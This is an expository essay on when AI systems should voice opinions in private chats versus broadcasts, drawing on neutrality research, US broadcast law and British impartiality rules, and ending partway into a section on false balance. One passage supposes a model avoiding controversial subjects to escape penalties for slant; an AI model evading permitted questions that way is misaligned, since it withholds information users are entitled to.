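# Opinion norms for AI in one-to-one chat and one-to-many broadcast

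## What opinion norms are, and how a broadcast differs from a conversation

An opinion norm for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a rule about when and how the system may state, imply or argue for a view on a contested question. A question is contested if informed people disagree about it because their values differ or the evidence is unsettled. Developers build these norms into their models through training and written instructions, and some publish them, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. The same model may answer a person in private, post in a public thread, write the summary above search results and supply the script for a news programme. People disagree about whether it should be more careful with opinions when it addresses many people at once.

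One person asks a chatbot in a private chat for its view on whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. Only that person receives the answer, and they can object to it and get a response. Another person asks Grok, the assistant on the social platform X, the same question under a politician's post, where anyone who opens the thread can read the reply. A radio station uses a language model to write its hourly bulletin, which includes an item on the tax. Every listener hears the same item, without having asked for it or being able to respond. If all three models produced the sentence "The case for a higher top rate is the stronger one," many people would accept it in the private chat but complain about it on the radio. They may be right, but it is not obvious which difference between the settings would justify their reaction.

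Private conversation with AI is no longer small compared with broadcasting. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users. These conversations can also change minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems moved people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. The researchers had instructed the systems to persuade, so the result shows how persuasive a model can be when no norm limits how it shares opinions.

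### What a norm can require or allow

An AI asked about the tax could practise reticence, which means withholding its own view while still informing the listener about present rates, current proposals and revenue estimates. It could aim for balance, presenting the significant views fairly without favouring one. A looser norm would allow a labelled opinion, where the AI favours the tax rise but says this is one view among several. Advocacy on request appears looser still: somebody preparing for a debate asks for the best speech against the rise, and the AI writes it. The speech is one-sided, but the listener chose the side, and the AI need not present the conclusion as its own.

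Reticence is easy to confuse with refusal, in which the system gives no answer. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) also describes avoidance, in which the system responds without answering the question. For example, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and is told that schools serve students between 5 and 18. The paper compares refusal, avoidance, presenting all reasonable viewpoints and labelling bias on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's freedom to get the information they want. None of the four does well on all five criteria. Refusal is safe, clear and fair but of little use. A labelled opinion is useful and clear, but the label does not make the content less biased. Presenting every reasonable view is fair but makes the answer longer and somewhat confusing.

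*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how people rate balanced AI answers and answers that take a side. The study covered 20 policy issues and 7,434 Americans, with questions such as "Do you favor or oppose increasing taxes on wealthy Americans?" Each participant gave a position on four issues, then read and rated one AI answer on each without knowing which model wrote it. Some answers were the ordinary output of five leading models. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write others, including one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence on trade-offs. On a scale from 0 to 1, one-sided answers scored about 0.75 with people who agreed with them and below 0.5 with people who did not. The balanced answer scored 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal side.

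On average, then, balance lowers approval only slightly, but the effect is larger in some cases. On abortion, approval among conservatives fell by 26% when a balanced answer replaced one that took their side, and a participant who read a balanced answer on school vouchers objected that "There are not two sides of this coin". The questions came from other people's Reddit posts, and participants could not reply to the answers, so they were closer to onlookers in a public thread than to a person in a private chat. Someone who has asked directly for an opinion may well have less patience with two paragraphs and a sentence on trade-offs.

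One norm is stricter than another if it permits less. A rule that requires reticence is stricter than one that allows labelled opinions, and a ban on advocacy even when the listener requests it is stricter still. A stricter norm is not necessarily neutral. A system that wrote speeches for a tax but refused to write speeches against it would be strict only with users who opposed the tax, and Fisher and colleagues warn that such one-sided refusals can bias a whole system.

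### Contested questions and settled facts

The tax question contains several smaller ones. The current top rate of income tax is a settled fact, and an AI that hedged about it would be unhelpful. How much revenue a higher rate would raise is a question of evidence, and estimates can reasonably differ because nobody knows exactly how far rich people would rearrange their affairs to avoid paying. Whether it is fair to take the money is a question of values. Balance suits the disputes about revenue and fairness, but applying it to settled facts creates false balance, which gives a weakly supported view the same standing as a well-supported one.

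Stray and colleagues kept to policy questions for this reason, asking about carbon taxes but not about whether the climate is changing. They add that most current controversies mix fact with value, since people also disagree about which sources to believe. An opinion norm therefore has to distinguish fact from value for each claim in an answer, rather than for whole topics.

Somebody must also decide which views count as significant. Stray and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for *k* positions and the population has *n* people, every like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people gets a place. With room for four positions, a view that a quarter of the country shares would qualify. This rule depends on how many people hold a view, whereas the definition of a contested question given above depends on disagreement among informed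 people. The two tests give different results when a large public believes something that the evidence contradicts, and a norm based on numbers alone would not exclude such a belief. Stray and colleagues expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, so seeking approval from both sides would push answers towards accuracy. That is a reasonable hope, but they leave it for later experiments to test.

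### Neutrality of aim, of treatment and of effect

People who ask for a neutral AI may want different things. Political philosophers met the same difficulty when they argued about whether the state should be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten explains the difficulty by distinguishing a state's intentions, the policy it adopts because of them, and the policy's effects. One can look for neutrality in any of the three.

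Neutrality of aim requires that a policy not be intended to help or hinder a particular way of life. Patten thinks this permits too much. A government might establish an official church without believing its doctrine, simply because the association makes the state look more legitimate to the majority. The policy would not be neutral, even though its aim was. Similarly, a developer who tunes a model to please its users may never have thought about taxation, yet the model's answers on it may still lean to one side. Stray and colleagues found that the ordinary answers of four of the five models they tested pleased liberals more than conservatives on average. Grok's answers showed no such overall lean, though on taxing the wealthy they pleased conservatives more. Readers could judge these answers without knowing what the companies intended.

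Neutrality of effect requires that a policy leave the rival sides no better or worse off relative to one another. Patten objects that almost no policy meets this standard. Even basic civil liberties disadvantage unpopular ways of life that survive only because people cannot leave them. The problem is worse for AI because, as Stray and colleagues point out, a system that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them. If a revenue estimate would persuade half the listeners, a norm of neutral effect would require the AI to leave it out.

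Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, under which the state accommodates rival ways of life equally and accepts that some may do better than others. For example, a local authority might open a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many softball players use it, but the few cricketers in town, who have the same right to the field, cannot raise two teams.

The nearest equivalent in AI is even-handedness, which means treating requests from opposite political sides with equal depth, quality and willingness. It has the advantage of being measurable. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses pairs of opposed requests on the same topic, following a rubric from the developer Anthropic. A judge compares the two exchanges, then rates each response separately for how fully it complies and how heavily it hedges. The gap is the "con" response's score minus the "pro" response's, and a positive gap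 means that the "con" side met with more refusal or more hedging. On the tax, one would request one essay for the rise and one against it. If the essay against were full of caveats and the essay in favour had none, the treatment would be uneven, even if every sentence in both were true.

Stray and colleagues define neutrality by how the two sides receive an answer. They exclude any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Among those that remain, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores. They call this the point of maximum equal approval. A flat refusal might have no slant and still fail this test, because both sides could find it useless. In their data, the balanced answer came closest to this point on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15%.

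These definitions rest on different ideas of what neutrality is for, and the difference matters for broadcasting. Stray and colleagues value neutrality because it keeps both sides using and trusting a common source of information. That reason is strongest when both sides do share the source, as they do a national news programme. Patten bases neutrality on each person's fair opportunity to live as they think best. Applied to AI, that concern would seem to cover private conversations as much as broadcasts. Patten adds, however, that governments have a reason of fairness to be neutral that does not bind private individuals in the same way. A company whose assistant talks with a billion people is neither a government nor much like a private individual, so much of the argument depends on which of the two one compares it to.

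Opinion norms don't require complete neutrality. Fisher and colleagues argue that it is impossible, because a moderate position is still a position and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They conclude that developers can only approximate it. Choosing norms for different settings therefore means deciding how close to neutral an AI should be in each, and what to give up to get there.

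### What makes a broadcast a broadcast

A broadcast, in the broad sense, is one message from one source to many people in any medium. A one-to-one chat is a private exchange in which an AI answers one person. The two differ in six features that usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell which difference matters, but each feature can occur without the others.

A public message may reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that the median reply from Grok on X in the spring of 2025 had 44 views.

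Radio listeners all hear the same words. A campaign letter sent to a million homes also gives its readers more or less the same words, even though mail is private. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, even when two people ask the same question.

When an AI answers in a public thread, a third person can notice a mistake and correct it. In a private chat, only the person who asked can object, and they asked because they did not know the answer. But a public mistake also reaches more people, so it is not clear in advance whether visibility calls for a stricter or looser norm.

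A solicited opinion is one the listener asked for. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) measures neutrality with a flowchart that first classifies the user's prompt and then applies editorial standards made for that type of prompt. This treats neutrality as a property of the question and answer together, so the answer can't be judged alone. If that is right, a bulletin is hard to judge because its listeners asked nothing. The only prompt came from an editor, and a fair response to the editor's instruction may not be fair to the audience. A public reply is also hard to judge, because one reader asked for it and the rest came across it.

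**Tailoring** means fitting a message to what is known about a particular listener or group. Fisher and colleagues describe two opposite policies. Under uniform neutrality, a system gives all users about the same answer to the same question, whatever it knows about them. Under reflective neutrality, the system shares each user's leaning. They credit the uniform policy with fairness and safety, and the reflective one with greater freedom for the user. A broadcast cannot follow the reflective policy within a mixed audience because everyone receives the same text, though a station can suit its whole output to the kind of people who tune in.

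A person in a chat can reply to the AI, for example by asking for the source of a revenue estimate or objecting that it leaves out people who move abroad. The AI can then concede, or it can answer the objection and become more convincing. Experimenters isolate this feature by comparing a conversation with a static message, a fixed persuasive text that the reader can't reply to. Some broadcasts let a few people reply, as phone-in programmes do with the callers who get through.

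The table scores five cases on these features. One is the search summary, such as Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary results. Fortune (2026) reported in May that AI Overviews reach more than 2.5 billion users. Another is the news presenter, a synthetic voice or figure that reads a script written by a model.

| | Private chat | Public reply | Search summary shown to millions | AI news presenter | One model holding a billion private chats |
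|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Audience size** | One | The asker and any onlookers, often few | Very large for a common search | Large | One in each chat, a billion in all |
| **Same words for everyone** | Only one listener | Yes, within the thread | Largely, for the same search | Yes | No, though the same leaning may recur |
| **Visible to others** | No | Yes | Partly: others can run the same search | Yes | No |
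| **Listener asked** | Yes | One did, onlookers did not | For information, seldom for an opinion | No | Yes, in most chats |
| **Tailoring** | Possible | Possible, to the asker | Limited | Only to the audience as a whole | Possible in every chat |
| **Chance to reply** | Yes | Yes, for onlookers too | Limited | No | Yes |

The private chat and the news presenter are at opposite ends of nearly every row, so it is easy to form intuitions about them. The search summary is harder to classify because it shares important features with both conversation and broadcast. Someone who searches for "wealth tax" has asked for something, and the text appears on their own screen. But many other people will read much the same words, few of them wanted an opinion, and a reader in a hurry may take the summary for the search engine's finding and look no further.

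The last column holds the main puzzle. Each entry on its own would fit an ordinary private chat, in which the listener asked, can reply, and is the only person present. But together the chats have an audience that no broadcaster has ever had, and they all come from a single source. If a million people took the tax question to a million different accountants, the accountants' leanings would vary and partly cancel out, whereas a million copies of one model may lean the same way. Correlated influence is influence that pushes many people in the same direction because it comes from one source. It requires neither identical wording nor a public message.

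Fisher and colleagues distinguish between the output level (a single response), the system level (everything one system produces) and the ecosystem level (all the AI systems in use). Neutrality at one level does not guarantee neutrality at another. Each answer about the tax might look reasonable to the person who got it, while small choices of emphasis made the answers as a whole favour one side. At the ecosystem level, several models with different leanings might offset one another, but only if people's use is spread among them. An auditor who read one private chat at a time could miss a leaning that would be plain in a sample of ten thousand, and users are even less able to detect it because they each see only their own chats.

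### Four candidate answers

One answer is that the norm should be stricter for broadcast. A broadcast reaches many people at once, including people who never asked for an opinion and cannot contest it, so an AI writing a bulletin should withhold its opinions or present a balance of views. The same AI may speak more freely to an adult who has asked what it thinks. Those who hold this view have to decide whether a billion private chats amount to a broadcast, because if so, the stricter norm would apply to those chats too.

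Others would make the norm **stricter for chat**. In a private conversation, the AI can learn what a person already believes, tailor its argument to them, and answer their objections with no one else watching. An opinion on the radio is public, so opponents and journalists can challenge it. On this view, an audience is a safeguard, and the AI should be most reserved when there isn't one. But private chat is also where people most often ask for an opinion outright, and where reticence is most likely to feel evasive.

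A third position is to have **one norm for both** chat and broadcast. The evidence about taxation is the same in both settings, and an AI that had a view in private but none in public would invite accusations of hypocrisy. Private answers can also become public when a user posts a screenshot or a broadcaster reads one aloud. A single norm would also be easier to state and check. People who agree on having one norm can still disagree entirely about its content, since it could be strict everywhere or permissive everywhere.

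The remaining answer is to base norms on features of the situation instead of the words "chat" and "broadcast". An AI might then be reticent whenever nobody has asked a question, whether it is writing a bulletin or making an unprompted remark to a single user. Limits on persuasion might apply wherever a message is tailored to its audience. For one model with a billion private chats, such norms could let the model answer each person's question directly while holding the developer responsible for the overall leaning of the answers.

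## Why the law asked broadcasters, and not newspapers, to be balanced

People who want a stricter opinion norm for broadcast have a legal precedent. From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, required stations to cover public controversies and to do so fairly. British broadcasters still have a duty of impartiality. Newspapers in both countries may be as partisan as they like, even though they also send one message to many people, so audience size can't explain the difference. Courts and regulators gave other reasons, some that depend on the physics of radio and others that might apply to AI.

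### The fairness doctrine and the equal-time rule

The FCC set out the fairness doctrine in a 1949 report on editorials by broadcasters. The doctrine required stations to cover public issues adequately and to reflect opposing views accurately. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), a station had to give the opposing side free airtime if no sponsor would pay for it, and had to find a suitable programme itself if nobody offered one.

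The doctrine required balance, but it let stations state their own opinions. The FCC had forbidden this in 1940, and the 1949 report lifted the ban. A station could then broadcast an editorial in favour of higher taxes on the wealthy, as long as it also gave opponents a fair hearing.

The equal-time rule is separate from the fairness doctrine and covers candidates for office. Under section 315 of the Communications Act, a station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer equal opportunities to every rival for the same office. Congress exempted newscasts, news interviews, on-the-spot news coverage and documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental. Only the fairness doctrine would have applied to an economist who argued on air for a wealth tax, and only the equal-time rule to a candidate who appeared in a cookery programme.

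### The argument of *Red Lion*

In November 1964 WGCB, a radio station in Pennsylvania, carried a 15-minute talk in which the evangelist Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook. Cook had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked for free time to reply and the station refused. The FCC ordered it to give him the time, and the station's owner challenged the order as a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech and a free press.

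The Supreme Court sided with the FCC, and Justice White's argument began with the scarcity of frequencies. Before 1927 the government did not control who used which frequency, and stations drowned one another out. White reasoned that if 100 people want to broadcast and there are only 10 frequencies, most of them must stay off the air for anyone to be heard. By contrast, he argued, the human voice carries such a short distance that half the country could talk while the other half listened, and half could likewise publish while the other half read.

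White reasoned that because frequencies are scarce, the government has to choose among applicants. No one has a constitutional right to be chosen, and a licence is only a temporary privilege. The government could have made several speakers share each frequency by giving each a part of the day or week. Requiring a licensee to give an opponent some time to reply is a smaller burden than sharing the frequency. White concluded that the government may treat a station as a "proxy or fiduciary" for the people the government has kept off the air.

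White's remaining premise was the listeners' right to hear. He argued that the First Amendment serves the public's interest in receiving a range of ideas, and that on a scarce medium this right outweighs the broadcaster's wish to exclude opponents. Scarcity and the licence allow the government to attach a condition, and the listeners' right is the reason that condition should be access for opposing views rather than, for example, a fee.

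The station owners objected that free replies would make stations avoid controversy. White called this speculative but said the Court could reconsider if the rules turned out to reduce coverage. The decision upheld the order about Cook and FCC rules on replies to personal attacks and political editorials. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* notes that it did not explicitly uphold the whole fairness doctrine, although the Court later assumed that it had.

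In a footnote, the Court declined to rule on two arguments that matter more for AI than anything it decided. One was that even if frequencies are plentiful, stations are economically scarce when the market can support only a few. The other was that Congress may limit the power of those who control the channels of communication, even without scarcity.

### Newspapers, and the radio in the living room

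Five years later the Court faced a similar rule for newspapers. The *Miami Herald* had published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' leader running for the Florida legislature, and refused to print Tornillo's replies. A 1913 Florida law gave candidates the right to a free reply, in as conspicuous a place and in the same kind of type as the attack.

Tornillo's side based its argument on newspapers' power over public opinion. When the First Amendment was ratified in 1791, almost anyone could afford to print a pamphlet. By the 1970s, only 4% of large American cities had effective competition between newspapers, and syndicated columnists gave readers across the country much the same opinions. Critics of AI now have a similar worry about a few models answering everyone's questions.

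In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), Chief Justice Burger, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, described this argument at length and did not dispute its facts. "However much validity may be found in these arguments", he wrote, an enforceable right of access needs some mechanism, and if that mechanism is government coercion, it conflicts with the First Amendment. Ordering an editor to print something is a command about content, just as forbidding it would be. Printing a reply takes money and space, and editors who expect this may decide it is safer to avoid controversy. Even a reply that cost nothing would interfere with the editor's job of choosing what goes into the paper.

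*Red Lion* and *Tornillo* are hard to reconcile on their facts. The Court dismissed the danger of self-censorship as speculative in the radio case, then relied on it in the newspaper case. In many towns, a second newspaper may have been harder to start than a second radio station. The clearest difference is that the government itself kept rejected applicants for a frequency off the air, whereas someone who could not start a rival to the *Herald* lacked money.

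In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court gave another reason for treating broadcasting differently. It upheld the FCC's power to act against a radio station that had played a monologue by the comedian George Carlin about words that no one could say on air. The Court held that broadcasting had a "uniquely pervasive presence" in American life and reached people at home, as well as children too young to read. Because listeners constantly tune in and out, a warning at the start of a programme misses many of them. The Court compared switching off after hearing the offensive words to running away after the first blow.

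This argument concerned indecency and does not transfer easily to politics. The lead opinion in *Pacifica* said that if speech offends because of the opinion it expresses, that is a reason to protect it. The pervasiveness of broadcasting might therefore justify requiring stations to keep swearing away from children, but not requiring them to give both sides of the tax question. The Court also stressed that its ruling did not cover a two-way radio conversation between a cab driver and a dispatcher.

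### Did the doctrine silence discussion?

The FCC stopped enforcing the fairness doctrine in 1987. *Freedom, Broadcasting, and the Public Interest*, published by CEI, a think tank that opposes such rules, sets out the agency's reasons. The FCC concluded that there were now so many outlets that scarcity no longer justified treating broadcasters differently from newspapers. It also concluded that the doctrine "actually thwarts the purpose which it is designed to achieve", because stations avoided controversial subjects to escape complaints.

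The two duties gave stations a reason to avoid controversial subjects. The FCC largely let stations decide how much to cover, so a station that said little about taxation ran little risk. A station that broadcast a forceful programme on the subject could face a complaint, legal costs and demands for free airtime. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, describe this risk as a tax on controversial speech.

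Politicians learned to exploit the fairness doctrine. *"Chilling" the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998) reports that Democrats monitored right-wing radio before the 1964 election and demanded replies under the doctrine. The campaign produced 1,035 letters to stations and 1,678 hours of free airtime. A Commerce Department official from the Kennedy administration later said the aim was to make such broadcasts too expensive to continue. The Democratic National Committee had helped to fund Cook's book and alerted him to Hargis's broadcast. The Nixon White House later threatened the television networks with fairness complaints, and its allies challenged the licences of the *Washington Post*'s stations in Florida.

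The television journalist Dan Rather told the FCC that when he worked at a radio station owned by the *Houston Chronicle*, journalists at the newspaper did not worry about the FCC, while those at the station discussed what it might think of particular reports. The comparison is useful because both newsrooms had the same owner, but it relies on one person's memory.

Hazlett and Sosa looked for a wider effect in the formats that stations reported to an industry yearbook, counting news, talk and public affairs as informational. The informational share of AM formats rose from 4.29% in 1975 to 27.60% in 1995, and 20.89 percentage points of that rise came after 1987, the year the FCC stopped enforcing the fairness doctrine. The FM share rose only from 4.64% to 7.39% between 1975 and 1995. In 1981 the FCC had dropped its guidelines on how much informational programming stations should carry, but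 this made little difference. The timing fits the claim that the fairness doctrine itself had held such programming back.

But repeal freed FM stations too, and they changed much less. Hazlett and Sosa explain this by sound quality. AM is worse for music but good enough for speech, so AM stations had more to gain from talk once it became less risky. The difference in sound quality also gave them a reason to switch even without repeal. They were losing their music audience to FM, which had overtaken AM in listening by 1979 and doubled its number of stations between 1975 and 1995. Because repeal applied nationwide and left no comparable stations under the old rule, researchers cannot tell from it how much of the rise came from each cause.

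Format labels also don't record what people said on air, so a station that argued one party's case all day and one that held balanced debates would both count as informational. The study is fairly good evidence that repeal brought more talk about public affairs, but it cannot show whether listeners heard a wider range of views.

Like broadcasters, AI models can have an incentive to stay silent. If a developer penalises a model for slanted answers but not for evasive ones, the model can avoid the penalty by avoiding the subject. A norm of balance therefore needs something like the FCC's duty of coverage, and developers need to enforce that duty as seriously as the duty of fairness.

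### What the FCC still enforces

The equal-time rule outlived the fairness doctrine, and the FCC has recently read the rule's exemptions more narrowly. In 2006 FCC staff decided that interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* were exempt as news interviews, and broadcasters came to assume that similar shows were exempt too. Revolutions in Communication's *Fairness Doctrine & the Equal Time Rule* quotes FCC guidance of 21 January 2026 that rejected this assumption and said each decision covers only the programme for which it was requested. The following month, CBS lawyers told the talk-show host Stephen Colbert not to broadcast an interview with the politician James Talarico. Colbert put it on YouTube instead, where the equal-time rule does not apply.

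The FCC also has a standard against deliberately distorting the news. In February 2025 it invited public comment on a complaint about how CBS had edited an interview with Kamala Harris, though its staff had already rejected the complaint. At the time, Skydance needed FCC approval to buy CBS's owner, Paramount. The FCC approved the purchase that July, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to receive complaints of bias. CEI sees this as pressure on news coverage, while the FCC's chairman presented it as a way to restore trust in the news. Either way, when a company needs an agency's approval, the agency can influence the company's journalism without making a formal finding against it.

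### Due impartiality in Britain

Britain kept its rules, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, requires **due impartiality** in news and in other programmes about political controversy and public policy. Ofcom's *Section five* says impartiality means not favouring one side over another, and "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters need not give every view equal time or represent every argument. What is due can vary with the subject, the type of programme and channel, what the audience is likely to expect, and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach. The *Broadcasting Act 1990*, an earlier basis for such rules, stated that due impartiality did not require "absolute neutrality on every issue or detachment from fundamental democratic principles".

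These rules are stricter than the fairness doctrine was in one respect, because a company that runs a British channel may not use it to express its own views on political controversies or current public policy. News presenters may not give their views on these subjects in news programmes either. The presenter of a discussion or "personal view" programme may argue for a wealth tax, but the programme or its series must adequately represent other viewpoints. Broadcasters must normally tell the audience at the start that a programme is a personal view, and Ofcom warns that this may not be enough. On major controversies, they must include a wide range of significant views in the same programme or in clearly linked and timely ones.

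Local radio has a lighter duty. It must not give undue prominence to particular views across its programmes as a whole, but it need not balance each series. Ofcom thus adjusts its standard to the setting, and an AI norm could do the same, with reticence for a news summary and labelled opinions where the user expects them.

The main test of these rules has been GB News, a channel with many opinionated presenters, some of them politicians. In 2023 two Conservative MPs interviewed the Conservative chancellor on the channel shortly before the Budget. Wiggin's *Ofcom holds GB News in breach of the due impartiality requirements* reports that Ofcom found against the programme after more than 40 complaints. In February 2025 the High Court overturned two of Ofcom's findings about a programme presented by the politician Jacob Rees-Mogg. The court held that Ofcom had misapplied rules for news programmes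 to a current-affairs programme.

In February 2024 GB News broadcast an hour-long programme in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, answered questions from a studio audience. Stanley (2026), in *A fine old mess*, notes that the channel had no similar programmes confirmed with other party leaders, though it said it was in talks with the Labour leader's office. Ofcom received more than 500 complaints and fined the channel £100,000. GB News challenged the fine in the High Court, where Mrs Justice Collins Rice upheld it on 4 December 2026 (*GB News -v- OFCOM*, 2026). The channel is considering an appeal, according to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026).

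Critics think that Ofcom still enforces the rules too weakly. Mortimer (2026), in *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*, reports that ministers are considering action on MPs who work as presenters. In October 2026 an MP put the criticism that Ofcom is too lenient to its new chair, Ian Cheshire, who replied by encouraging two prominent critics to set up a left-wing version of GB News. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, treats this exchange as a misunderstanding of the law. Cheshire's reply implies that channels could balance one another, but the rules require balance within each service.

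Ofcom itself had taken the stricter view in its dispute with RT, the Russian state broadcaster. According to the law firm Wiggin, RT argued that its viewers already knew the dominant view from other media and had chosen RT for the Russian perspective. Ofcom declined to count views that the audience might have met elsewhere, because it held that broadcasters should not provide impartiality only implicitly.

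### Which of these reasons apply to AI?

An AI-written bulletin on a licensed radio station uses a scarce frequency, and the station has the same duties as if a person had written the script. If the station releases the bulletin as a podcast, the frequency no longer matters. Private chats don't need a frequency either, and a million people can use a chatbot at once without drowning one another out. In this respect a chat resembles the face-to-face conversation that White contrasted with radio.

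A radio station that uses AI has a licence, and the government can attach conditions to it. A chatbot's developer generally does not need a licence to publish its answers, so any official rule on a chatbot's political leaning, such as the Federal Trade Commission's proposal on ideological bias, would need another basis. If governments began to license AI models for safety reasons, they would gain the kind of leverage over speech that the Nixon White House had over television. The case for licensing would have to include protection against using licences in that way.

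In *Red Lion*, the listeners' right to hear justified adding voices to a station's output, but not removing the station's own opinion. A bulletin on the wealth tax could satisfy this right by including the tax's opponents. In a private chat, the same right seems to favour an AI that gives a user the strongest case for either side on request, and it provides little support for reticence.

White also quoted John Stuart Mill's view that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them. An AI that writes one paragraph for each side does not meet that standard, because a single author chose and worded both. Links to the best advocates on each side would come closer, whether in a chat or in a bulletin's online text.

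The captive-audience argument applies to someone who hears an AI bulletin in the kitchen as much as to any other radio listener. It applies less to a chat user, who has asked a question and expects an answer. The user is less prepared if they ask for help with a tax return and the AI adds that the rich pay too little. Even then, *Pacifica* offers little support for a rule against political opinions, since it treated an opinion's offensiveness as a reason to protect it. Its concern for children is more relevant to chatbots, but that concern supports limits on indecent material more clearly than it supports neutrality.

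**Power over opinion** is a reason for balance that applies to AI in both settings, and it may be strongest for one model with a billion private users. American law never accepted this reason as enough on its own. *Red Lion* left the question undecided, and *Tornillo* rejected it as a justification for a compulsory right of reply. But *Tornillo* was about what a government may force a publisher to do. Burger called a responsible press "an undoubtedly desirable goal" that the law could not impose. A developer that chooses balance for its own model is making the kind of editorial decision that *Tornillo* protects.

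### Are a few dominant models a new scarcity?

The scarcity argument could be revived by pointing to a scarcity of models instead of frequencies. Only a few companies run the assistants that most people use, and very few newcomers could afford to build a rival. *Red Lion* left this kind of economic scarcity undecided, and Tornillo made a similar complaint about newspapers. Neither precedent would help a government that wanted to impose balance on chatbots, but the small number of providers might still give developers a good reason to adopt it voluntarily.

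The obvious reply is that users can switch assistants. A listener in 1964 could not create another frequency, but someone who distrusts one assistant's answer on the wealth tax can ask another within a minute, or look for a newspaper article. The FCC reasoned similarly in 1987, when it decided that the variety of outlets served the public's interest in diverse views.

Switching is less effective when people have settled habits. White made this point about radio, where existing stations kept an advantage because listeners were used to them. But he traced that advantage to the government's original choice of licensees, and popular chatbots have not usually gained their users through government selection. Users also need a reason to switch, and someone who sees only their own chats may never notice a slant.

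The alternatives must also differ. Four of the five models that Stray and colleagues tested leaned the same way on average, so switching between those four might change an answer's style more than its politics. The case for treating dominant models as scarce depends less on the number of companies than on how similar their models' answers are. If the models' leanings varied widely and people consulted several, the market could supply much of the balance. Otherwise, RT's dispute with Ofcom is the closer parallel, because a user who receives one slanted answer has not heard the other side just because another company offers it.

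A large audience does not by itself create a duty to be balanced. The radio station WGCB sold Hargis 15 minutes of airtime for $7.50 and still had to give Cook a chance to reply, while the *Miami Herald* did not have to print Tornillo's reply. Moving Colbert's interview to YouTube took it outside the equal-time rule, regardless of how many people watched it there. In British local radio, reach can affect how strict the duty is, but only for stations that already have one.

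## What editors mean by impartiality, and what research says about it

No American law requires a news agency to be impartial, but the Associated Press (AP) tells its staff not to declare their views on contentious public issues in any public forum, including personal social media accounts. The AP supplies the same reports to newspapers and stations of every political leaning. If one of its reporters posted that a wealth tax was theft, some of those customers would doubt the agency's next story about the tax. Many newspapers restrict their reporters similarly but also publish columnists who argue for one side every week.

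### Reporters, presenters and columnists

When a newspaper covers a wealth tax, its reporter describes the proposal and quotes supporters and opponents. A columnist may condemn the tax as theft under the heading "Opinion", and an unsigned editorial may give the paper's own view. All three pieces reach the same readers, so the writer's role and the label on the piece, rather than audience size, explain why only the reporter has to withhold an opinion.

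Under the Editorial Guidelines of the BBC, Britain's main public broadcaster, audiences should not be able to tell from its output what its journalists and news presenters personally think about political controversies. These staff may still offer professional judgements based on evidence. A correspondent can say that a revenue estimate rests on a doubtful assumption, or that a bill is unlikely to pass, but not that a tax is unfair. An AI that followed this rule would be more useful than one that avoided every judgement.

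The BBC revised its guidelines in 2025 to make impartiality a key consideration in all output, not just current affairs, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. The BBC had recently dropped a documentary about doctors in Gaza because it "risked creating a perception of partiality". The magazine Documentary asks whether everyone's perception counts equally, and whether a broadcaster can ever avoid giving somebody that impression. A developer that judged its model by the number of complaints would have the same problem, because people also complain about correct answers they dislike.

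These rules also extend to social media posts. In March 2023 the BBC took Gary Lineker, the presenter of its main football programme, off the air for a post criticising the government's language about asylum seekers. People disagreed about whether the rules for journalists should apply to him, since he did not present the news. That September the BBC issued new guidance that kept the strictest limits for news staff and senior managers. Presenters of other major programmes could give views on political issues but could not campaign for or against a party.

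Editors make such rules because they expect audiences to connect what a presenter says in one place with what the same person says elsewhere. A company that used one named assistant both to read bulletins and to chat would have the same problem, since an opinion given in a chat could make listeners doubt the bulletins. This is a reason to apply the same norm to both. The company could use separate names, as a newspaper has separate reporters and columnists, but the same model might still write under both names.

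Newsroom rules also leave some room for private opinion. The AP's rule covers public forums, so a reporter may tell a friend what they think of the tax. This is a weak precedent for a looser norm in chat, because a reporter talks privately with far fewer people than a popular assistant does. Ofcom's *Broadcast Code Section 5* bars presenters who may express opinions from using the advantage of regular appearances to promote them in a way that compromises due impartiality. This condition fits a popular assistant better, because an assistant that somebody consults every day appears more regularly than most presenters.

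### False balance

A reporter who quotes both sides of every dispute risks false balance. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, looked for this in American reporting on climate change. They found 3,543 news stories about global warming in four leading newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and sampled 636. In 340 relevant stories, they recorded how each treated the claim that humans were contributing to the warming.

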